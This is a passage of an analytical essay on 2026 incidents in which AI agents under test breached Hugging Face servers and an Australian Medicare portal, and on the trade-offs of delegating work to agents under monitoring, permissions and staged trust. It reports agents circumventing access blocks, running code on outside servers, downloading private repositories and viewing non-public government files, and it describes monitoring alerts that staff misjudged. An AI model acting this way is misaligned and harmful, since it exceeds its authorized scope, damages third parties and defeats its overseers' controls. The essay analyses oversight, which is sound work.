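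OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into accounts at other services and some of OpenAI's internal systems. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 20, about a week after the peak, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were to blame.

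OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Staff noticed an agent using the message board in May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call misjudged its importance and decided that the test didn't need to stop. A shortage of reading time doesn't explain the failure. If the messages averaged 50 words, reading all 70,000 would take about 240 hours, or a week's work for six people. OpenAI could easily have assigned six people to read them if it had known that the messages mattered.

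In the second case, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines in Australia as part of an internal test. When a government website for Medicare statistics blocked access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent viewed non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

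The breach happened on June 18, and OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on August 11. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify the Australian government, by emailing a public mailbox. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. It is also investigating why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays in Canberra too.

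Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and its models breached three outside organizations, according to Anadolu Agency. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for such behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

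The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under different conditions from agents in ordinary use. They had far more computing power for each task than customers get, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. They also ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, which would have detected the incident, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

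OpenAI made those findings itself, after the event. Even if the incident rate fell a hundredfold, the number of incidents would stay the same if a hundred times as many agents were doing similar work. The Medicare case is also harder to dismiss as a product of the test, because any office worker could give an agent that research task. But outsiders can't calculate an incident rate for either setting without knowing how many comparable runs ended harmlessly.

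### What the incidents cost in output

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was adopting strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Halts AI Training After Security Incident Raises Concerns*. It also delayed the release of Astra. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now restricts network access in its tests and alerts staff to problems within 30 minutes. If nobody resolves a problem, the work pauses automatically, so a shortage of people to answer alerts would limit how much the agents can do.

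In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of software tools, the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had enough chips for all this work, but during those weeks it was limited by its ability to keep agents under control.

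A company can still gain from delegation despite pauses like these. Suppose greater authority lets its agents produce 25% more, the gain that Anthropic reports for pull requests. A two-week stoppage would reduce a year's output by about 4%, and the company would lose the whole gain only if it stopped for more than ten weeks a year. But this calculation leaves out the losses to Hugging Face and the Australian government, which had no share in the gain. As in Catalini and colleagues' model, a company that counted only its own losses would delegate too much.

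A firm that loses confidence in a model may have to pause every agent that runs on it, whereas losing confidence in one employee doesn't stop the others from working. The pause could stop thousands of agents on the same day, including many that have done nothing wrong. An organization that depends on one model therefore risks losing most of its AI workforce to a single incident, however many chips it has.

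### Reversible actions, narrow permissions and staged trust

An organization can still delegate more carefully by letting agents act alone where it can undo their mistakes, blocking the most dangerous actions outright, and extending agents' authority as they prove reliable. Auto mode already does some of this.

The case for delegating reversible actions to agents is strong because repairing the damage can take far less time than reviewing every action. Suppose the organization in the earlier example could undo 90% of the 352 harmful actions, at an hour each. The repairs would take about 317 hours, while reviewing all 2 million actions for ten seconds each would take over 5,700. Nobody could undo the other 35 or so harmful actions, but the organization could prevent many of them by requiring a person to approve actions of those kinds.

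But an organization can repair only the damage it notices, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. Some actions that look harmless are also irreversible. Auto mode lets an agent read files within a programmer's own project because reading changes nothing on the computer. But reading a confidential file cannot be undone, and most of what the agent did wrong in Australia was viewing information.

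Narrow permissions need no human attention once someone has set them. Nuro's engineers forbid certain commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company. But permissions protect only as well as the technical barriers that enforce them, and in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases agents got past barriers meant to stop them. Tight permissions also make agents less useful. Denying an agent access to a customer database keeps it from leaking the data, but the agent then has to ask a person more often because it can't answer most customers' questions.

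Staged trust is a good way to establish that an agent is fairly safe, but a poor way to establish that it is extremely safe. If someone checks 30,000 actions and finds no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of the agent's actions are harmful. At ten seconds per action, that takes about 83 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require checking 3 million actions, which would take over 8,000 hours. These figures assume that checkers never miss a harmful action, which is hard to believe given the experiment with paid testers.

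Evidence that an agent is safe may also stop applying when a firm switches to a new model, gives the old one more computing power or assigns it a harder task. An agent that is safe alone may not be safe in a group. For example, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined gradually, after others had started. Before letting supervised agents work independently, a firm would have to test them in groups of the size it plans to use.

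Even after its results with paid testers, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. How much this limits delegation depends on how common such changes are. If 1% of actions need human review, 10,000 reviews can cover at most a million actions, even if the checker handles everything else perfectly. If 10% need it, the maximum is 100,000. A software company can lower the share that needs review by keeping backups and testing changes on copies of its systems, but a hospital or an army has fewer ways to undo its agents' mistakes.
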